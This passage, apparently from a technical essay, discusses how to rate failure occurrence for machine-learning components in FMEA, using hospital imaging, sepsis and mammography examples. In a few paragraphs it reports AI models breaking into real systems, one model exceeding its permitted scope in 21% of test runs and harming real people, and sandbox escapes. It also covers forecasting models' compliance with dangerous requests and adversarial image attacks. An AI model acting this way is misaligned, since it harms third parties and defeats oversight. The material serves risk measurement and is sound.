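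The argument applies equally to conventional software, so Pai was right to see an inconsistency, but there is a practical reason to treat learned components differently. Reviewers of an ordinary program can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is in effect the training data, and formal proof methods don't scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, can't handle software whose inner workings resist analysis. Statistical evaluation could in theory cover such software, but Ladkin describes its use for safety-related software as controversial.

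### Failures per image, per scan or per try

A failure rate also needs a unit. The lesion worksheet counts failures per scan. Suppose a scan consists of 300 cross-sectional images and the model makes an error on 0.01% of images, independently of one another. The share of scans with at least one error is then 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. On the TG-100 scale, the same model gets an O of 1 per image and an O of 9 per scan. Real errors tend to cluster because neighbouring images look alike, so the true share would probably be below 3%, but finding it requires counting failures per scan.

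An hourly accident target requires a much lower error rate per picture, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If any single misread picture could cause an accident, a target of one accident in a billion hours would allow about one misreading in 10¹⁴ pictures.

When a model's answers vary between tries, its occurrence rating depends on whether one success is enough. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when one success across several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Their failure rate is therefore zero, 2 to 4%, or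 about 14%, depending on the measure, which would earn an O of 1, 9 or 10 respectively. None of these is a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

An occurrence rate can also count cases in which the failure had no chance to occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems after a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth that the first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, so the rate fell by a factor of about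 2,500 even though the number of known incidents rose. The first stage of the wider search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access, so most of the added transcripts probably gave the models no chance to break in.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a single test by the UK AI Security Institute, and that its actions affected real people and organizations. Every run had internet access, so the 21% applies only to runs where the model had the opportunity. It can't be converted into a rate for the model's general use unless someone knows how often users create similar situations.

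The missed lesion in row A has the same structure, because it can happen only when a scan comes from the rare type of scanner and shows a lesion. Suppose that 5% of the hospital's scans come from that scanner, 10% of those show a lesion, and the model misses 10% of these lesions. The product is 0.05% of all scans, the rate behind row A's O of 3. Per opportunity, the rate is 10%, which is an O of 10. The worksheet's per-scan rate is the right one for planning the hospital's workload, but the per-opportunity rate matters more to a patient with a lesion who is being scanned on that scanner.

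### Reading occurrence off an accuracy score

A team with no failure records often relies on judgement. Mercolli and colleagues gave their non-robust model an O of 3 because they reasoned that ordinary variation between scans wouldn't affect it much. They prefer assessments based on data but say that reliable data are often missing. Their worksheet is only an illustration, but it shows how easily judgements can be inconsistent, because they rated nearly the same event twice and got different results. They gave the three causes of a faulty prediction occurrence ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding probabilities on the TG-100 scale add up to 0.08%. In the next step of the workflow, where a physician interprets the result, they listed a faulty output from the model as a cause with an O of 6, or 0.2 to 0.5%.

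Almost every model comes with test results, which seem a better basis for rating occurrence. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) proposes estimating the failure rate from accuracy, so a lesion-detection model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. Ranjith also tells teams to consider real-world performance and how often each scenario arises, but gives no method for combining these with the 6%.

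The TG-100 scale assigns an occurrence rating of 10 to any failure rate above 5%, so the rule would raise both of the lesion model's own failure modes to O10. The missed lesion would score 360 and the false alarm 160, while the file-format fault, which isn't a prediction error, would stay at 20. The missed lesion would now rank first, as it did under expected loss, but only because both prediction errors would have the same occurrence rating, leaving severity to decide their order. A real change in the model could also go unnoticed. Ranjith warns of a model whose accuracy slips from 94% to 87% over six months. Its failure rate more than doubles, from 6% to 13%, but its occurrence rating would stay at 10.

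The rule fails even when accuracy is high. If rows A and B covered all the errors of the invented model, the model would be about 99% accurate, and the rule would give the missed lesion an O of 7 or 8, although its rate in the worksheet corresponds to a 3. An accuracy score combines every kind of error, whereas each row of an FMEA requires the rate of one failure mode from one cause.

Accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms. If 6% of scans show a lesion, a program that never flags anything is 94% accurate and misses every lesion. Developers often add scans with lesions to a test set so that they have enough to count, which makes the mix of errors in the test differ from the mix in the clinic. To rate the occurrence of misses, a team needs both the share of lesions that the model misses and the share of the hospital's scans that show a lesion, for each cause that has its own row.

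EASA's paper describes a more careful way to get from test scores to probabilities. The developer first lists the failure modes and picks a suitable measurement for each. The developer then estimates the generalisation gap, the amount by which errors on new data exceed errors on the training data, and adds a margin for it. Finally, the developer works out how later processing steps change the result and looks for regions of the input where errors are unusually common. This search matters because, as EASA points out, the error estimates are averages. These can mislead, according to the National Academies, because training reduces the overall error rate by allowing more mistakes on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones. Errors on data from a rare scanner, for example, would barely affect the average.

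### What a clean test can show

Suppose the hospital tests the model on n scans and finds no failure of a given kind. Zero failures don't prove a rate of zero, but they do limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p and the scans are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the 95% level, set this probability to 5%:

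(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a component has no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A team can also use it to work out how many failure-free cases it needs before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a chosen value.

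| O on the TG-100 scale | Rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 60 |
| 7 | 1% | 300 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A single failure raises the last figure from 30,000 cases to about 47,000. A good model can also fail this test by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.001%, a tenth of the maximum the claim allows, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 cases.

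A small test leaves the occurrence rating uncertain even when it finds failures. Five misses in 10,000 scans would match row A's rate of 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%, which covers occurrence ratings from 2 to 5. Row A's RPN could then be anywhere from 72 to 180, above or below the threshold of 125 that the ion-beam developers used.

A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year would take 18 months to collect 30,000, which is slow but possible. Knowing the right answer for each scan is harder. If the doctors who mark the test scans are wrong on 0.1% of them, the answer key contains 30 errors, ten times the three failures expected from a model with a failure rate of 0.01%. Doctors can recheck every scan on which the model and the key disagree, but this won't reveal lesions that both missed.

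The test cases must also be representative, and for a single failure mode this can reduce the number needed. Under the shares assumed above, only about 30 of 6,000 randomly drawn scans would come from the rare scanner and show a lesion. The other 5,970 would give no information about row A. The team could instead collect 30 such scans directly. If the model found every lesion, the rule of three would put the miss rate for that group below 10% and the rate of this failure across all scans below 0.05%. The National Academies similarly advise engineers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios and measure the error rate in each.

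The saving depends on having thought of the group and knowing that it makes up 0.5% of scans. Thirty suitable scans may also be hard to find, since a shortage of them caused the problem. If the invented model misses 10% of these lesions, it has only about a 4% chance of passing by finding all 30.

### Rates too low to test

An O of 1 on the TG-100 scale means one failure in 10,000. Aviation authorities set a much stricter target for failures that could destroy an airliner, usually below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years.

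Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that no statistical method avoids it. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, also need far too much testing. Another approach is to run several separately written programs and take a vote. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives a tiny number, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing. EASA similarly asks developers who duplicate the function of a learned component to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. Two models trained on the same scans could easily make correlated errors.

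Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A rational observer who starts with no firm opinion and watches a system run for t hours without failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at only about 50%. Strong confidence in a very low failure rate therefore has to come mostly from sources other than the test.

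Conservative Bayesian methods try to use that other evidence without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, a statement of how likely every possible failure rate is before testing, and few engineers could defend one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask for less. In a simple version of the approach, the engineer states only one belief, such as a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some low value ε. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least favourable answer. After n cases without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit b is at least

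θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If the limit for the lesion model is 0.01%, a team that was 90% sure before testing that the failure rate was no higher than 0.001% needs about 8,300 failure-free scans to be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit. A team that was only 50% sure needs about 32,700, more than the rule of three requires.

The approach makes the basis for the initial confidence explicit, but its use for learned components is limited because they offer little such basis. With a conventional program, the initial 90% might rest on a clear specification, careful code review and perhaps a mathematical proof. A model trained on examples has little of this. A team that writes down 90% because the developers have a good reputation is still guessing, but at θ instead of the occurrence rating.

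These results matter less for most hospital worksheets, because choosing between an O of 3 and an O of 4 doesn't require showing a failure rate of one in a billion, and a few thousand well-chosen scans can provide a lot of useful evidence. They are more important where a learned component could kill many people at once, and EASA's refusal to accept machine learning at the top two levels looks sensible in those cases.

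### What carries over to a new version

All of this evidence applies to one set of trained weights. Retraining may change every weight, and the new version can fail on an input that the old one handled correctly. A bearing manufacturer who improves the seal still has a good idea of how the steel will behave, but developers who retrain a model have no comparable part that they can assume is unchanged.

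Failure rates can change from one version to the next. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the successor to Mythos 5 was less likely in controlled tests to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. In an invented example, an unwanted behaviour appears in 40% of test scenarios with one version of a model and in 4% with the next. The TG-100 scale would barely reflect this difference, because 40% is an O of 10 and 4% is an O of 9. A team that carried over the old rate would overstate the new one by a factor of ten. If the rate had risen instead, the team would understate it.

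The count of failure-free cases therefore has to start again at zero. With software, a team that kept its 30,000 scans and their correct answers can run the new version on all of them within days. But once developers have studied the failures and trained the next version to avoid them, a clean result shows that they fixed those failures and is only weak evidence about new scans. Using fresh scans for each version avoids this problem, but the more versions a team tests, the more likely it is that one passes by chance. If 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 0.01%, each has a 5% chance of processing 30,000 scans without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is 64%.

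Ranjith recommends comparing a retrained model with its predecessor in every scenario. This helps catch a general decline, but the totals can still hide new failures. If the old version missed five lesions in 10,000 scans and the new one misses three, those three may be lesions that the old version found, and their cause may not yet be listed on the worksheet.

Some of the confidence in an old version can carry over to a new one if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the conservative Bayesian approach to this case. As a rough calculation, a team that is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate meets a limit, and 90% confident that the new version is at least as good, can be at least 85% confident that the new version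 meets the same limit. After a second such update, this minimum falls to 75%.

Regulators can also slow the updates. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's later rule proposal would at first keep safety-related AI systems from learning continuously while in use. A model left unchanged can build up a service record, but its known faults remain until the operator decides that an update is worth losing that record.

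### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Under the rule of three, a test case that nearly failed counts the same as one that passed easily. If a team could measure how close each case came to failing, it might learn more about rare failures from a small test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for language models, which choose their words partly by chance. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it has never done so in a single-answer test. This is the f(x) of the earlier formula. They convert it to a score,

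ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst query among 100,000, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

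The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When it used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. By the rule of three, a test of 900 queries with no failures would only have ruled out failure rates above 0.33%. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a risky model look safe.

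The work also shows how even a small failure probability per query can make a failure likely over many queries. If the model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is the failure probability of each query. With 100,000 queries at 0.001% each, that chance is 63%.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for events absent from the sample, but coarse for an FMEA. On the TG-100 scale, going from 0.01% to 0.1% adds three points to the occurrence score. Three more points would double the missed lesion's RPN. The forecasts also depend on ten data points, so a different sample can shift them. The researchers checked them only up to a thousand times the size of the test. They kept the type of query the same, and say that changes in user behaviour could make the forecasts inaccurate.

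The method would need changing for the lesion model, which always gives the same answer for the same scan, so p is exactly 0 or 1 for each scan. A team could instead use the model's internal score for each lesion and count how many fall just above the cut-off for flagging. That might predict ordinary near-misses, such as small or faint lesions, fairly well. It would help less with row A, because a model trained on few images from a certain scanner may give a large, obvious lesion a score near zero, and the scores of lesions from familiar scanners do not predict this.

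The National Academies describe the same difficulty with novelty detectors, programs meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. Engineers can hold back some known types of unusual input, measure how many the detector catches, and extrapolate to a larger training set. The estimate is valid only if future unusual inputs resemble the ones they held back, and they can't check that before the system is in use.

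## How distribution shift changes the occurrence rating

A model's failure rate at one hospital applies to another only if the two hospitals' scans are similar. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Such a shift can change the occurrence rating by several points even when the model stays the same.

### Splitting the rate by context

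The earlier formula for a failure rate summed over every possible input, which nobody can list. A team can sort the inputs into contexts instead, such as types of scanner, and work with far fewer terms:

p = Σ w(c) × r(c)

Here w(c) is the share of inputs in context c, and r(c) is the probability of failure in that context. Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use such a profile in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* to estimate the probability that a learned classifier misclassifies a random input.

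How often users trigger each fault can matter more than the number of faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. But users with different habits might trigger one of the 5,000-year faults every week.

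Row A of the lesion worksheet has a rate of 0.05%, or an O of 3. The earlier example reached that rate with a scanner that produces 5% of all scans, where 1% of that scanner's scans lead to this miss. A much rarer scanner with a much higher miss rate would give the same figure. Suppose the hospital uses the unfamiliar scanner only for patients who probably have the disease. It produces 0.2% of all scans, half of those show a lesion, and the model misses half of these lesions. The miss then occurs in 25% of the scanner's scans, and 0.2% × 25% is also 0.05%.

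A second hospital installs the same model and copies the worksheet. It uses the unfamiliar scanner for the same kind of patient, but that scanner takes 16% of the hospital's scans.

| Assumption about the scanner | Hospital | Share of scans | Scans that produce the miss | Rate | O | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, often misread | First | 0.2% | 25% | 0.05% | 3 | 108 |
| Rare, often misread | Second | 16% | 25% | 4% | 9 | 324 |
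| Common, seldom misread | First | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 3 | 108 |
| Common, seldom misread | Second | 16% | 1% | 0.16% | 5 | 180 |

With the often-misread scanner, the RPN triples from 108 to 324. But if radiologists still overlook 1 in 100 of the misses, undetected misses rise 80-fold, from 5 to 400 per million scans, and the expected loss on the earlier cost assumptions rises from $500,000 to $40 million.

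The second hospital can't tell from the copied worksheet whether its O should be 5 or 9, because an O of 3 doesn't include the share or the miss rate that produced it. An occurrence rating is therefore meaningful only when its operating conditions are recorded with it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* compares this to antibiotic resistance. Hospitals keep tables of which drugs work against their local bacteria, and doctors don't assume that another hospital's table applies to their own patients.

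### What can change in the sum

The simplest shift is a change in the mix of cases, which alters the shares w(c) but not the failure probabilities r(c). According to the National Academies, this often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is installed at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the model is worst at those cases.

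If a team knows r(c) for every context, it can account for a change in the mix of contexts by putting its own share of each into the formula. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate version of this calculation that also tracks uncertainty. In the paper's tests, as Zhao reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would see about 13% wrong answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 41%. These mixes are illustrative and not based on measurements of what real users ask.

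The calculation also assumes that r(c) is the same for everyone in a context. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed an older language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two users who ask the same questions in different formats could therefore have very different failure rates. Splitting the context by format would fix this, but the team has to know that format matters.

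A shift can also change the relation between an input and its correct answer. Suppose new guidelines lower the size threshold for a lesion from 6 millimetres to 4. The scanners and scans stay the same, but the model starts missing lesions on the day the guidelines take effect. r(c) rises while every w(c) stays the same, so a hospital that only monitors its mix of scans will not notice the change.

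A new, untested context is the hardest change to score because it adds a term with an unknown r(c) to the sum. If a new type of scanner supplies 1.5% of scans, the new term could be anything from 0 to 1.5%, which covers occurrence ratings from 1 to 8. A test with no failures on the old scanners gives an upper bound of 3/n, but doesn't narrow that range. The National Academies expect new contexts even when a system stays within its intended use, since new kinds of vehicle appear on roads and new diseases appear in hospitals.

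### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Real deployments usually combine these changes. The best-known medical case is a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

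*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. The missed cases were 4.4% of stays, which gives an occurrence rating of 9. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from later evaluations elsewhere that range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is about as good as Epic had reported.

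Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the University of Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researcher considers imprecise. Because the two sides were to some extent measuring different failures, the drop from Epic's figures overstates the effect of moving the model to new patients.

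Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, avoid this problem by using one definition of sepsis at four US health systems, across 227,091 hospital visits. The original model ran silently at all four, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An updated version had a higher AUC at every site, from 0.82 to 0.92, but the sites had first tuned it to their own past patients.

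To compare sites, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the updated model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one. The failure rates per visit, calculated here from their published percentages, still differ:

| Health system | Threshold (0 to 100) | Visits with sepsis | Missed cases per 1,000 visits | O for a missed case | False alarms per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 16 | 8 | 163 |
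| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 26 | 9 | 112 |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 14 | 8 | 58 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 7 | 7 | 39 |

The model misses 40% of sepsis cases at every site, so the differences in missed cases come entirely from how common sepsis is. The false alarms differ mainly because the model is worse in Michigan at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. A shared threshold would have made the miss rates differ between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

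### Changes over time

Conditions at the same hospital can also change within a few years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammogram model on the records of 115,973 British women, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The model found more cancers than the first human reader. Its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, was 6.3% on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% on the same manufacturer's newer machine.

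The researchers then ran the model silently at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds set on the older data. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services running those sites, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found, so nearly all the extra recalls would have been false alarms. The model still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but at the old thresholds it marked too many as suspicious.

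Newer machines probably explain only part of this. Based on the earlier results, even a complete switch to them would have produced a recall rate of only about 10.9%. The study also points to changes in the patients and in how the human readers worked. Raising the thresholds brought the model's recall rates down to 6.7% and 10%.

For a language model, w(c) can change within days. In August 2025, a bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, where the answers were worse. The bug misrouted 0.8% of requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. The bug was the same throughout, but w(c) rose twentyfold. The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% for customers who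 reached the model through Amazon and below 0.0004% for those who used Google's cloud. Anthropic doesn't give the share of misrouted requests that got a bad answer, so the failure rate is unknown.

Changing the instructions given to a model can also change its behaviour. InfoQ (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic added a limit on answer length to its coding tool's standing instructions, after weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the limit after four days. Neither change would have appeared in a worksheet that records only the model's version number.

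### Estimating errors without the answers

The direct way to rescore occurrence is to collect new cases, find the correct answers and count the errors. But the answers can take a long time to arrive. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues needed records covering 39 months after each mammogram to count the cancers that screening had missed. Researchers have therefore developed several methods for estimating a model's accuracy from new inputs alone.

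Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a model's confidence scores to estimate its error rate on unlabelled data. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of the scans in a labelled test set. They find the confidence level that 2% of those scans fall below, then measure what share of scans from a new hospital fall below the same level. If 5% do, they estimate an error rate of 5% there. On a wide range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

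Each method relies on something staying the same:

| Method | How it estimates the new error rate | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Counts low-confidence outputs | The link between low confidence and error |
| Reweighting by input | Weights old errors by how common each kind of input now is | The correct answer for a given input |
| Reweighting by class | Weights old errors by how common each correct answer now is | What the cases in each class look like |

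Reweighting by input also requires every kind of new input to appear in the old data, so it can't handle a scanner nobody has tested.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same new inputs are compatible with different error rates. A simplified example shows why. A crude program flags every scan with a bright spot. At its first hospital, 10% of patients have a lesion. Spots appear on 90% of scans with lesions and on 10% of healthy ones, or 18% of all scans. At a new hospital, 34% of scans have spots. There are at least two possible explanations:

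- Spots are more common, but a spot means the same as before: half of the scans with one show a lesion. The program then misses lesions on 0.8% of scans and raises false alarms on 17%.
- Lesions are three times as common, and they look the same as before. The program then misses lesions on 3% of scans and raises false alarms on 7%.

The occurrence rating for a miss is 7 under one explanation and 9 under the other. More unlabelled scans won't show which explanation is right, because both predict spots on exactly 34% of them. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class proportions and some input features to change together, but it has to assume that only a few features change.

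Models' confidence scores are often too high on unfamiliar data. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the scores separately for each class, because overconfidence tends to be worse when one class is rare, as lesions are. Their performance estimates were accurate on medical images with several kinds of scanner-related shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that confidence-based methods underestimate the error rate after a shift. It instead compares the overall mix of a detector's outputs with the mix of correct answers in the training data. This worked better on measured radar data, but the overall mix could stay the same if a detector misses some targets and reports an equal number of false ones.

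These methods are useful as warnings but poorly suited to row A. If the model misses a lesion and confidently labels the scan healthy, a confidence threshold counts the error as a correct answer. Labelling a few scans would help more. If the miss occurred in a quarter of scans from the unfamiliar scanner, a sample of 20 labelled scans would have a 99.7% probability of including at least one.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

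So far, w(c) has depended on the hospital, and a team could in principle estimate it by counting cases, but an attacker can choose it. If the attacker finds the context with the highest failure probability and sends the model only inputs from that context, the failure rate becomes the largest r(c) instead of the weighted average.

Suppose a certain pattern of faint noise always makes the model miss a lesion, and occurs naturally on one scan in ten million. At that rate, its O would be 1. But a person with access to the hospital's image files could add the noise to every scan that shows a lesion, and the model would miss every lesion. Ten years without such an attack would be weak evidence that the next year will be free of one, because somebody may have discovered the pattern recently.

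The possibility of an attack also affects what a team should measure. Dong and colleagues criticize tests that only check whether any small change to an image can fool a model. They prefer to estimate the proportion of such changes that fool it, since almost no model is perfect and every application tolerates some risk. That is sensible for accidental variation, but a capable attacker may need only one change that works, however small the proportion.

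According to the National Academies, the best models on a well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images get little more than 70% right. That implies a failure rate of almost 30% per attacked image, but scoring O also requires an estimate of the share of images that somebody will attack. Past frequency is somewhat useful where attacks are constant, as with spam, but attackers adapt, so the rate before a new filter is installed is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

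Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat reliability and security separately. Reliability can be assessed assuming ordinary use, while security requires a threat model that describes who might attack and what they could do. An FMEA team could apply this distinction by rating the accidental failure in its own row and recording the attack elsewhere, with the access an attacker would need and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Giving the attack an O of 1 because it has never happened would be a mistake.

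### Fixing the conditions and rescoring

A team can still use occurrence ratings if it restricts the model to conditions it has tested, writes those conditions next to the rating, and scores the row again when they change. Zhao gives an example of such a statement for a customer-support system. It specifies the users, the version, the kind of conversation and the failures that count, and allows acceptance only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5%. The decision holds for a set period, as long as changes stay within set limits.

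For row A, the statement might set O at 3 for this version of the model as long as the unfamiliar scanner supplies no more than 0.2% of scans. This condition is easy to check because image files normally record the scanner type. If the share doubled to 0.4%, the rate would reach 0.1%, which would raise O to 4 and the RPN above the threshold of 125.

Ranjith recommends an investigation after any sustained 5% drop in accuracy. The move to the second hospital wouldn't trigger one, because raising row A's rate from 0.05% to 4% lowers accuracy by slightly less than 4 points. A trigger tied to equipment changes would catch the move. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new model of slide scanner as a major change that calls for full revalidation, but asks only for a limited comparison when a laboratory replaces a scanner with another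 of the same model. Where possible, it suggests running some slides through both the old and the new set-up and comparing the results.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues used the recall rate as their trigger because it is available within days. They wanted the model's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. After the adjustment, one service met this target, but at the other the model's rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's. A limit on recalls is also better at catching false alarms than missed cancers, since a model that misses more cancers recalls fewer women.

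Kelly, Wilson and colleagues estimate that measuring the detection rate for one subgroup to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A service that reads 20,000 mammograms a year would need five to seven and a half years to collect that many from a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients, and the equipment may well change again before then.

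Restricting use also has drawbacks. If the second hospital doesn't use the model with the unfamiliar scanner, 16% of its scans are read without the model's help, and these come from the patients most likely to have a lesion. Some conditions are also harder to enforce than a list of scanners. Excluding new diseases, for example, requires a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, and such monitors also make errors.

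Many hospitals lack the staff and data to rescore regularly. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology models as largely manual and reactive, relying on user complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. Even a company with far more resources can overlook a trigger. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the misrouted requests, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not at first connect them with that day's change to the traffic, which they regarded as routine.

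## Failures whose causes are not understood

Anthropic's misrouted requests were caused by an ordinary software bug that engineers could find. When a model itself gives a wrong answer, there may be no comparable cause to find. This is a problem for FMEA because the occurrence rating in each row of the worksheet applies to a cause.

In mechanical engineering, the cause is usually a physical process such as fatigue or corrosion. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) describes early classifications of failure that recorded how a part deforms or breaks, the forces acting on it and where it fails. Engineers can combine this information with the part's material and shape to predict its reliability. The life of a metal bracket that cracks from fatigue, for example, depends on a high power of the stress it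 carries. With an exponent of 5, cutting the stress by a fifth makes the bracket last about three times as long. The team can therefore justify a lower occurrence score for a thicker bracket before testing one to destruction.

### The argument from unknown mechanisms

The case against rating learned components in this way runs as follows:

1. A team assigns O to a cause, so it has to know what the cause is.
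2. If a failure has several causes, the team has to separate them to rate each one.
3. A preventive measure earns a lower O because it removes or weakens a cause.
4. For many failures of learned components, nobody can identify the cause, separate it from the others or confirm that a measure has removed it.

An occurrence score for such a failure therefore lacks its usual support, although the failure can still have a rate. The invented hospital can count missed lesions without knowing why the model misses them, if it tests enough suitable scans. But it can't divide that count among causes or predict how far a remedy will reduce it.

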